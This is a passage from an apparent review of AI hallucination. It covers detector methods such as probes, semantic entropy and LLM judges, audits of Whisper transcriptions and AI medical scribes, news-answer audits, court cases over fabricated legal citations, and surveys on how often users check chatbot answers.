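Even detectors that need no training can perform worse when the subject changes. *HalluScan* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.66 on commonsense questions, 0.60 on questions built around misconceptions and 0.55 on ordinary search queries. The small models it tested answered 2.5% of the commonsense questions and 93% of the misconception questions wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that asking a model to reason step by step can hide the signs that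 detectors use, which is a concern now that many chatbots reason this way by default.

A probe that works on one test may keep most of its accuracy on another or lose nearly all of it, and the published results give no reliable way to predict which. Newer evaluations measure how much accuracy carries over. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on Arabic question answering, has one task with new questions and another with both new questions and new models.

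### Scoring each claim separately

A score for a whole answer doesn't show which part is wrong. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SPANUQ*, give the example of a sentence that calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. A method that scores the whole sentence gives it 0.52, which is hard to act on. SpanUQ marks separate spans of text and gives "Polish physicist" 0.08 and "1901" 0.81. (She won in 1903.)

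SpanUQ is a probe that learns to predict what repeated sampling would have found. For each training question, the model writes one main answer and 20 further samples. A judge model splits the main answer into claims and decides whether each sample supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The training label is

u = contradicting samples ÷ (contradicting + supporting samples)

If 16 samples contradict a claim, two support it and two don't mention it, u is 16/18, or 0.89. The probe learns to predict each claim's position and label from the hidden states of the main answer. Once trained, it needs no extra samples and adds less than 3% to the time of one pass through the model.

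The method trains a separate probe for each model, and its AUROC was between 0.908 and 0.944 on five models. The test labels each claim by whether the model's own samples mostly contradict it, not by whether the claim is false, so these scores can't be compared directly with the much lower ones in OpenHalDet.

A human check gives a better idea of SpanUQ's practical value. Five annotators judged 2,000 spans from one model and found 18.6% of them wrong. After the researchers removed the fifth that SpanUQ rated most uncertain, 10.5% of the rest were wrong. At those rates, a text with 100 claims would contain about 19 errors, and about eight would remain among the 80 claims left after removal. About half the flagged claims were wrong, and they accounted for a little over half the errors. Every other method in the same test did worse.

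### Errors that a model repeats

Zhang and colleagues describe their labels as "blind by construction" to a confident error that recurs in every sample. Semantic entropy and any other method that treats agreement as a sign of truth also miss such errors, because a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it each time it is asked.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how well detectors catch errors that a model repeats. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question and called the error repeated if all 16 meant the same thing. They then tested how well detectors could tell repeated errors from right answers, and did the same for varying errors. The table gives the range of AUROC scores for four open models on trivia and science questions.

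| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probes on the model and a second model, same question set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

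Semantic entropy was the best training-free method for detecting errors that varied between samples, but the worst for errors the model repeated. Its score on repeated errors often fell below 0.5 because these errors have almost no entropy while some right answers have a little, so the method ranked those right answers as riskier. The scores of probes fell less, which suggests that the hidden states contain some sign of the error even when the model always gives the same answer.

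A detector's AUROC is an average over wrong answers, so it depends on the mix of varying and repeated errors. On trivia questions with Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy scored 0.92 on varying errors and 0.52 on repeated ones. If half the errors were repeated, its overall score would be about 0.72. A high share of repeated errors could therefore be another reason for the low scores in OpenHalDet.

In two model families, with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that holds for current frontier models, sampling and comparing answers will detect a shrinking share of their mistakes. Guo and Li's theorem on limited memory is consistent with this finding, since it predicts that a model will assign some falsehoods as much confidence as facts.

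Researchers have tried to detect repeated errors using only the model itself. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, add slight random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measure how much this changes the gradient, the adjustment that a training step would make to the model's weights. They expect the gradient to change less for a fact learned from many contexts than for a memorised error. On questions that two models answered consistently, the method's AUROC was 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The method needs full access to the model, and Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag true facts that are rare in the training data, which are the ones a user is least able to check from memory.

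A second model helps because models tend to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen repeated one. The method in the last row of the table therefore passes the answer through another model and probes that model's hidden states as well. In a smaller test, the largest gain came from a bigger model made by a different company. But two models trained on much the same internet text will still repeat some of the same misconceptions, which a probe on the second model can't be relied on to reveal.

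### Checking the answer against documents

To catch false sentences that a model would repeat every time as easily as those it would write only once, a detector needs evidence that doesn't come from a model's memory. One approach is to split the answer into sentences, find relevant passages for each, and decide whether the passages support it, contradict it or don't mention it.

Many tests of this approach use RAGTruth, a collection of almost 18,000 answers that six models wrote from supplied documents. People marked everything that the documents contradicted or did not support. They found unsupported content in 9.3% of GPT-4's answers and in more than half of the answers from some weaker models.

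*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compares several detectors on 2,700 of these answers. The paper's own method gives the documents, the question and the finished answer to a separate "observer" model, averages its hidden states over the words of the answer, and fits a linear classifier to the averages. Since the observer needs only text, the method also works on answers from closed chatbots.

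| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| MiniCheck, a model trained to check claims against a source | 0.66 |
| Four observer models, asked whether anything is unsupported | 0.42–0.73 |
| LettuceDetect, trained to mark unsupported words | 0.86 |
| Probe on the same four observer models | 0.88–0.89 |
| Best probe and LettuceDetect, averaged | 0.92 |

Asking a small model for its verdict on a text worked much worse than reading the same model's hidden states on that text. One model almost never answered yes. When the researchers trained the probe without answers from one of the six writing models and then tested it on that model's answers, the AUROC fell by only about 0.02. This is better evidence of transfer than most probes have, although the subjects and types of task stayed the same.

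These tests are easier than real use because the documents are supplied, whereas in real use a search has to find the right passage first. If the search finds nothing, the detector can only report that a claim lacks support, though the claim may still be true. If the search finds a page that repeats a false claim, the detector will mark the claim as supported. Ackermann and Emanuilov's tests avoid both problems by using a complete and accurate database, but few questions have such a database.

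### Using a second model as the judge

Larger models are better judges than the small ones that Rathmayr and colleagues prompted. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared gpt-6-sol, a current general-purpose model from OpenAI, with five "decision models", which are cheap and return a label and a probability instead of text. On 2,675 RAGTruth answers, three of the six judges had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on good and bad answers), but they made very different mistakes.

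| Judge | Bad answers missed | Good answers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 82.7% |
| jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | 82.5% |
| pplx | 31.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% |

Judging the whole set cost about $11 with gpt-6-sol and $0.09 with pplx. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6% when pplx decided the cases it was most confident about and another decision model decided the rest, still at a small fraction of gpt-6-sol's cost. Some of gpt-6-sol's false alarms may be real errors that the human annotators missed, in which case it is more accurate than the table shows.

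A judge can also work without documents, using only what it learned in training. In a test of this approach, gpt-6-sol had a balanced accuracy of about 82% on factual errors. That test included many errors that GPT-4o had planted in otherwise correct answers, and planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. A judge without documents can also share the misconception it is supposed to catch.

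Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, had GPT-5 check 605 sentences against fictional company documents. It flagged all 104 planted errors and wrongly flagged 19 of the 501 supported sentences, or 3.8%. This rate isn't directly comparable with gpt-6-sol's 28.8%, because Liu and colleagues counted whole answers. At 3.8% per sentence, a correct answer of ten sentences would have a 32% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms were independent.

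### Checking citations

Citations are easier to check than most claims because they identify the source to look up. A program can extract the author, title and year, search a bibliographic database, and compare the result with what the model wrote. It has to compare every detail, because a citation to a real paper can still be wrong. The paper that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly credited to Andrej Karpathy exists, so a check that only searched for the title would have missed the error.

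A failed search doesn't prove that a cited work is invented, since no database is complete and a reference to a real work may contain a typing error. The orthodontics study by Allaf and Ozcan relied on such searches, so it probably overstated the number of invented references. Still, a failed search is a good reason to look further. Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing fabricated citations, and Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treated these as failures to verify, not as excusable errors by the tool.

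Even when a cited article exists, it may not state what the model cites it for. To catch this, the program must obtain the full text, find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the claim. This is the same task as in RAGTruth, but paywalls and much longer documents make it harder, so error rates for citations are probably higher than those for RAGTruth.

### What makes a score usable

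A person who has to check an answer needs to know where to look. SpanUQ and LettuceDetect mark particular words, and GPT-5 in the study by Kamei and colleagues marked sentences. The observer probe and the judges that Liu and colleagues tested rate only the whole answer, which is enough for software that withholds doubtful answers but leaves a human reader to search the text. (How people respond to such marks is a separate matter, which trials of interfaces have examined.)

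The score should also be calibrated, but the scores of confident judges often aren't. Averaged over five types of error, gpt-6-sol gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its verdicts and made 69% of its mistakes at that level, so a reader who checked only its less confident verdicts would miss most of its mistakes. SpanUQ's scores are very well calibrated, but they measure disagreement between samples. A score of 0.8 predicts that four out of five samples that address the claim would contradict it, which isn't the same as an 80% chance that the claim is false. The annotators found that 22.3% of the claims marked highly uncertain by its sampling labels were correct.

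Calibration can also fail when errors become rarer. Rathmayr and colleagues found that their best probe's F1 score fell from 0.76 on the full test to about 0.40 on answers from the two models that made errors about 10% of the time. The cause is the same base-rate effect that makes speech detectors imprecise on ordinary recordings. At an error rate of 10%, if the judges made mistakes at the rates shown in the table of judges, about 27 of every 100 flags from gpt-6-sol would be right, compared with 70 from pplx.

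Which judge is better depends on what happens after a flag. A hospital with staff to check every flagged summary might accept gpt-6-sol's false alarms to miss only 6% of the bad ones. Someone reading alone would probably start ignoring a warning that is wrong three times out of four, and might be better served by pplx, even though it misses almost a third of the bad summaries. Even a good detector misses some errors. In the SpanUQ test, about one in ten unflagged claims was wrong, so a reader can't treat an unflagged claim as verified.

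## Audits and incident records of systems in use

Researchers choose benchmark material to test a system, often to strain it. To learn which errors reach ordinary users, someone has to check a sample of a product's output against a recording or the facts, or collect cases in which people discovered errors.

### Whisper in the spring of 2023

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) audited the version of Whisper that OpenAI sold to developers in 2023. The recordings came from AphasiaBank, a research collection of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. The interviewers ask everyone for much the same things, such as the story of Cinderella or a description of some pictures. The researchers cut nearly 40 hours of these interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and sent them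 to the service with its default settings.

"Careless Whisper" looked for invented text without listening to every segment. It transcribed each segment in April 2023 and again in early May, because the invented words tended to change from one run to the next. The researchers then checked by hand the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and ran longer than the human transcript. In one segment the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April Whisper added "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", and in May it added a different recipe, with egg wash.

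At least one of two transcription attempts contained a confirmed invention in 187 segments, or 1.4%. Of the 26,280 transcripts from both attempts, 312 contained an invention, or 1.2%. Both figures are probably too low, because the method misses any invention that came out the same way twice.

The researchers judged 38% of the 312 to be harmful in kind, or about one in 220 of all transcripts. Nineteen per cent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% made up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% imitated an authority such as a broadcaster or a website (some did more than one). The worst examples are plainly harmful. In one, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript adds that he killed a number of people. But the categories are broad enough to count "Thank you for watching!" as false authority and an added "That's my daughter" as an inaccurate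 association. The 38% therefore covers words that could do harm in a bad setting, and nobody traced an injury to any of them.

Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education (1.8% and 1.1%). They suspected that pauses contributed. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% for the control group. Within each group, segments with invented text had slightly more time without a detectable voice than the others.

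In their regression, going from 15% to 41% empty time raises the odds of an invention by about 28%. Each additional word raises them by about 6%, and speakers with aphasia said fewer words per segment (12 versus 16), which lowers their odds by about a fifth. After adjusting for both, the odds are still about 44% higher for speakers with aphasia, although that estimate is uncertain. On these figures, pauses account for only part of the gap. Better evidence that silence can cause inventions comes from the later laboratory experiment in which Barański's group added silence to clean recordings.

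Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 segments in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper. Whisper still invented text in only 12 of them, nine from speakers with aphasia. Luck does not explain a fall that large, because about four in five of the segments that went wrong in one spring run had also gone wrong in the other, so most of the 187 should have failed again if nothing had changed. The researchers also reran 250 other segments and found one new invention. That sample is too small to give a new overall rate, since one in 250 is compatible with anything from almost zero to about 2%. The 1.4% rate describes Whisper in April and May 2023, and anyone quoting it should include that date.

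The researchers also sent the 187 segments to services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI and found no comparable inventions. They concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favours the competitors, though, because it used only segments on which Whisper had already failed. A fair test would also include segments on which the others were likely to fail. HALAS later found inventions from all seven recognisers it tested, some of which are unrelated to Whisper.

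### What one per cent means for a long recording

Even a low rate of invention per segment makes some invention likely in a long transcript. Language Log's *Psychotic Whisper* calculates that if each segment has a 1% risk of containing an invention, an interview of 100 segments has a 37% chance of containing none (0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times). For an hour of ten-second segments, the chance falls to about 3%.

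This assumes that inventions occur at random. A reader of the post objected that they probably cluster in noisy recordings, leaving most interviews with none and a few with many. The objection is reasonable, so 37% is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary interview and too optimistic for one recorded in a noisy room.

The calculation helps with some alarming numbers that appeared in the press. In October 2024 two Associated Press reporters, Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *OpenAI’s transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers who used Whisper. One researcher, who was studying public meetings, had found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. A developer had found them in nearly all of 26,000. These people were counting whole transcripts, and public meetings are long, so their experience does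 not contradict a rate of about 1% per sentence. Nor does it confirm that rate, because nobody published how they chose the transcripts or what they counted. (Schellmann is also an author of *Careless Whisper*, so the article and the audit are not fully independent of each other.)

### Clinics that deleted the recording

The reporters' more important finding was that more than 30,000 clinicians in 40 health systems were using a tool that the company Nabla had built on Whisper, although OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". Nabla had adapted Whisper to medical language, and its tool transcribed and summarised consultations. The company estimated that the tool had been used in seven million visits.

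Nabla's tool then erased the audio, for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told the reporters: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Deleting the recording does protect the privacy of a medical consultation, since the company can't leak audio it no longer has, but it also removes the only evidence anyone could use to check the transcript.

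Nabla said that it required clinicians to edit and approve each note. A doctor can recognise an invented drug without a recording, but it is harder to be sure, at the end of a day of consultations, whether a patient denied having chest pain or never mentioned it. Once the recording is deleted, only the doctor and the patient can check the note, from memory, and the patient may never see it. An outside auditor cannot check it at all, so the article could report how widely clinics used the tool but not how often it invented something.

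### Counting errors in scribes' notes

Ambient scribes are products that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. They can make errors both in recognising the speech and in summarising it. Several audits from 2025 and 2026 have counted these errors, and their counts differ widely.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in July and August 2024. Thirty-one physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them, usually on the day of the visit. The scribe had left out something the physician would have included in 18% of the checked notes, and had invented content in 11.5%. The physicians thought 5.3% contained an error that could seriously harm the patient if uncorrected. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to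 start aspirin, which the doctor had not proposed, and another said that a patient had diabetes.

The doctors who caught these errors had seen the patients and knew what had happened, which is a strength. But they were also volunteers and early adopters, and they were looking for errors because the hospital had asked them to. The count leaves out any errors they overlooked.

Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing data for 960 notes. Physicians had changed nothing in 14.9% of them. An unchanged note may have been checked and found good, since physicians had no complaint about 68% of the notes they evaluated. The differences among physicians may be more revealing. The average share of the scribe's words that a physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of that must be a difference in taste, but such a wide range makes it doubtful that having a clinician review every note is a uniform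 safeguard.

Ontario approved AI medical scribes even though evaluators had found errors in their notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that the provincial purchasing agency gave every bidder the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals check the notes. Of the 20 scribes it later approved, nine invented content, such as a statement that there were "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned an examination for masses. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

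The accuracy of the notes made up 4% of a bidder's score, and a presence in Ontario made up 30%. A product could score zero for accuracy and still pass. Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes by hand, but the scribe software did not have to make them confirm that they had.

These figures count products, so they do not mean that 45% of notes in Ontario contain an invention. With only two recordings, a scribe that erred on one note in five would have about a one in three chance of being caught. The consultant Will Falk, a critic of the report, pointed out that newer systems had appeared since the tests (CanHealth, 2026). However, the vendors ran the recordings themselves and sent in the results, so they could have submitted the best of several attempts.

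### How the reviewer changes the rate

The most detailed and most recent audit is *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and examined the 565 resulting notes. None of the consultations involved real patients. Many were recordings of doctors with actors, and the researchers wrote 40 themselves.

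Claude Opus 5 searched the notes for errors and flagged 13,678 possible ones, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each tried to refute all 5,898 by comparing the notes with the transcripts, and a third model settled disagreements. The models upheld 618 findings, but many were duplicates, and Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 distinct errors. The errors were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total.

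Some of these errors would be hard to notice in a finished note. In a telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient but could not. One AI scribe's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and a scribe recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could lead a hospital to withhold a drug the patient urgently needed. When a patient's name was inaudible, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

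The test setup may partly explain the invented names and dates, because the researchers gave the scribes no patient record, and a hospital's system would often fill in these details. The rate falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates.

Fox and colleagues then changed only the standard for upholding an error. On a sample of the notes, the reviewing model had upheld 9.3% of the proposed errors under a strict instruction, and it upheld 79.0% under a lenient one. The share of sampled notes judged to contain a failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. If a hospital compares two scribes using their makers' own figures, any difference may therefore come from how the notes were reviewed rather than from the scribes.

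A doctor who co-wrote the paper checked 21 of the findings and upheld 20, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. The researchers had also mixed in 13 proposed errors that the models had rejected, and the doctors judged all of those genuine too. The strict standard may discard many real errors, in which case 31.3% is too low, or doctors may tend to agree with whatever they are shown as a possible error. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish these explanations.

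Omissions are a particular problem for this method. A companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), notes that omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in three audits by human reviewers, but only 23.1% of the findings by Fox and colleagues. It also reports that language models do little better than chance at noticing when something is missing from a note, since there are no words to check. Still, 15.4% of the notes had a verified omission, close to the 18% that the doctors at Davis found.

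Rates per sentence look much lower than rates per note. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which doctors annotated 12,999 sentences of notes written by language models and found 1.47% of them invented. They considered 44% of the inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. If inventions were independent, a note of 20 sentences would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one, which is higher than the rate per note from Davis.

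| Audit | Sample | Invented content | Omitted content | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from real visits | 11.5% of notes | 18% of notes | The physicians who saw the patients |
| Auditor General of Ontario | 20 products, two simulated visits | 9 products | 17 products, in at least one test | Medical evaluators |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 notes, no real patients | 29.3% of findings (all additions) | 15.4% of notes | Language models, with samples checked by doctors |
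| Asgari and colleagues | 12,999 sentences | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences | Doctors |

These rates don't measure how much worse an AI scribe is than a doctor typing. Fox and colleagues mention one comparison by a company that sells scribes. Its reviewers marked hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes that physicians had written for the same visits. The company has an obvious interest in that result, and to find hallucinations in a fifth of doctors' own notes, the reviewers must have counted some ordinary differences of memory or judgement. But doctors do record things that did not happen, and an audit without human notes for comparison cannot show what a clinic gained or lost by switching.

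### Errors that users report

Hospitals can also rely on users to report errors. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) covers 50,123 visits in which physicians used a scribe made by Abridge and could send comments from inside the app. They commented on 467 visits, or 0.93%, and all the comments came from 55 of the 470 physicians. If confabulations had been as common as at Davis, about 5,800 of these notes would have contained one. That estimate is rough because the two hospitals used the technology differently, but comments of every kind amounted to less than a tenth of it. A physician who finds an error can correct it in a few seconds and has little reason to report it.

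Surveys, by contrast, can make hallucinations seem more common than they are. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, a trial in outpatient clinics, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. The 47% is a share of people, not notes, so it counts someone who saw one hallucination in 200 notes the same as someone who saw one every day.

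Staff can report only the errors they notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes errors that a cardiology clinic caught in its scribe's output. The scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, and the heart drug nebivolol into a remark that the patient was having no fun. An examination that never took place is much easier to miss when it is described in the usual phrases, so user reports probably underrepresent plausible errors.

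### Answers about the news

The largest audit of this kind for chatbots is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Of all the answers, 31% had a significant problem with sources, such as a missing or misleading attribution, and 20% had a major inaccuracy.

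The widely quoted 45% figure is not a rate of confabulation, because it can include answers that are entirely true but credit the wrong broadcaster. Even the 20% figure combines invented details with outdated information. Results also differed widely between products, so the average depends on which assistants the journalists included. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, so it is important that the marking criteria were published, but this competition is not a reason to dismiss the result.

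The journalists gathered the answers in mid-2025, and their audit shows that web access had not solved the problem in the products of that time. All four companies have since replaced their models, so nobody can tell from this audit whether the 2026 versions do better.

### A register of court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions worldwide that deal with confabulated material, usually citations of cases that do not exist. He generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party relied on such material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though he makes some exceptions.

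Charlotin's register held 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison wrote about it in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025). It held 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Charlotin added about five cases a day between those two dates. American cases that involved a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with another 361 by mid-October 2026. Willison had hoped in 2023 that the publicity around an early case would "inoculate" other lawyers, but it evidently did not deter enough of them.

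Growth in the register is not evidence that lawyers' chatbots are getting worse or that lawyers are getting more careless, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. In the following invented example, the number of new entries per year rises tenfold while the error rate halves. In the first year, lawyers file 10,000 briefs written with AI, 1% contain a fake case, and courts notice a tenth of those, which adds 10 entries. The next year, lawyers file 50,000 such briefs, 0.5% contain a fake case, and judges who now know what to look for notice 40% of those, which adds 100 entries.

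Comparisons within the register have the same weakness. Of the 1,492 American entries in October, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. People without a lawyer may be more likely to trust a chatbot's citations, or more of them may use one. The register also cannot be used to rank products. Of the 587 entries involving lawyers, 466 do not identify the tool. ChatGPT is named most often in the rest, but it is also the best-known chatbot.

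The reported number of court cases affected by AI depends on who counts them. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases affected by AI in 2026. The barrister Matthew Lee's UK list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. The Bureau's count also includes some cases that are not about invented law, such as one in which a police officer had asked Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make a judge weep.

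The register does show that confabulated text gets past professionals and into important documents, in many countries and in ordinary disputes about contracts or employment. Most of the recorded errors are fake citations, but in a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. A program that looks up citations would not have caught this, because testimony has to be checked against the trial record. The courts also explain in detail who should have done the checking and why.

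### Where courts place the duty to check

*Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, made the problem famous. Lawyers for a passenger suing the airline over an injury filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers and the court could not find the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by the citations and submitted what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Charlotin's entry records that Judge Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and had them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

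The judge punished the lawyers both for the original mistake and for bad faith, because he found that they had avoided the truth after others pointed out the problem. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his statement that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The episode also shows why asking the same chatbot for more detail does not verify its answer, since a model that can invent the name of a case can usually invent the text of the judgment.

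By 2026, courts had lost patience with lawyers who said they had not known the risks of using AI. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that one judge fined a lawyer $1,000, required a three-hour course on AI in legal practice, and wrote that ignorance of the risks "is no longer an excuse".

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees from the same year, the defendants told the court in January that the other side's brief contained made-up quotations and made-up statements of law. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the other side's lawyer admitted the next day to having revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. Although the defendants had already pointed out the errors, the correction removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of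 the cases in place.

Brinsa adds that the lawyer chaired the firm's subcommittee on AI, and that the firm already had an AI policy and had trained over 200 staff. The lawyer had to pay $2,500 personally, but the firm was not sanctioned. The cited cases were real and a search for their names would have found them, so checking the citations required reading the decisions.

A case like this can show that training lawyers is not sufficient, but not that it is useless. If training had led a hundred of the firm's other employees to catch a false citation before filing, none of those citations would have reached a court or a register. Measuring the effect of training requires a comparison with people who did not have it.

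A lawyer who buys a specialised product still has the same duty. In *Farris*, decided by a federal appeals court in April 2026, the lawyer had used CoCounsel, an AI product from the legal publisher behind Westlaw. Vaquill quotes the court as saying that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". A 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), supports that view. It found that legal research tools with access to real case law still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. *Handling Hallucinations* also mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". The Delaware lawyer failed the second requirement.

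Courts also consider what a lawyer does after someone finds the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, another appeal from 2026, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. The register has a further bias because lawyers who withdraw a fake citation as soon as they notice it may never appear in a decision. Its cases therefore probably show worse conduct than is typical.

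The best-known decision about a member of the public misled by a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. A customer relied on the airline's chatbot for its rules on bereavement fares. The chatbot was wrong, though the correct rules were elsewhere on the airline's website. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, responsible for its own statements. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The customer had no reason to know that one page was more reliable than another.

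The exchange took place in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may not have been a language model. The decision is therefore weak evidence about confabulation, but the tribunal's reasoning does not depend on how the chatbot produced its answer. Other courts need not follow the decision, because it came from a small-claims tribunal.

The two lines of cases are consistent if the duty to check belongs to whoever presents the text as reliable. A lawyer does that by signing a brief, and an airline does it by putting a chatbot on its website. Blanchard and colleagues infer that a notice saying a chatbot can make mistakes gives an organisation only limited protection. The evidence that such general warnings change what users do is also weak. Neither rule covers a person who asks ChatGPT a question at home. Unless they pass the answer on to somebody else, no court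 has to decide whether they should have checked it, and checking is left up to them.

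## What users believe and what they check when left to themselves

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). Of these, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time, 3.9% said they never did, and 1.4% said they always did. Nearly all (95.4%) were at least somewhat confident that they could judge whether an answer was accurate.

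Both figures are weaker than they sound. The survey listed seven steps, such as looking online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or discussing the topic with a friend, and asked how often people took each one. The 94.7% appears to include everyone except those who answered "never" to all seven or "always" to all seven. If so, it includes people who rarely discuss the topic with a friend and take no other step, as well as people who look up every answer but never consult an expert. On the confidence question, "somewhat" was the second-lowest of five options, and 45% of people chose "quite" or "extremely".

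Other questions in the survey suggest less checking. On a five-point scale of agreement, the statement "I often double-check AI responses for accuracy" averaged 3.41. But people leaned very slightly towards agreeing that they assume answers are accurate unless proven otherwise (3.10), and that they check only when something seems obviously false (3.12), which few confabulations do.

Surveys with different wording give very different results. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified it. These results need not conflict with the 94.7%, because someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully be counted in the 94.7%, in the 66%, and among those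 who don't regularly verify.

### Why people can't report the errors they miss

Even honest and observant users can't reliably tell how well they catch errors. Suppose a user receives 100 answers in a month, ten of them wrong, and checks ten at random. On average, one of the checked answers will be wrong. If the user catches that error, they can truthfully report that they verify answers, have recently found an inaccuracy, and feel able to spot mistakes. The other nine errors go unnoticed, so they don't lower the user's confidence.

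In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of people said they had come across a false or inaccurate chatbot answer in the previous 30 days. This figure includes only errors that people noticed. We can't tell from the survey whether the other 19% rarely used chatbots, asked easy questions or missed every mistake. In a later experiment, the same researchers showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each, and participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as right ones (3.63 against 3.78 out of 5).

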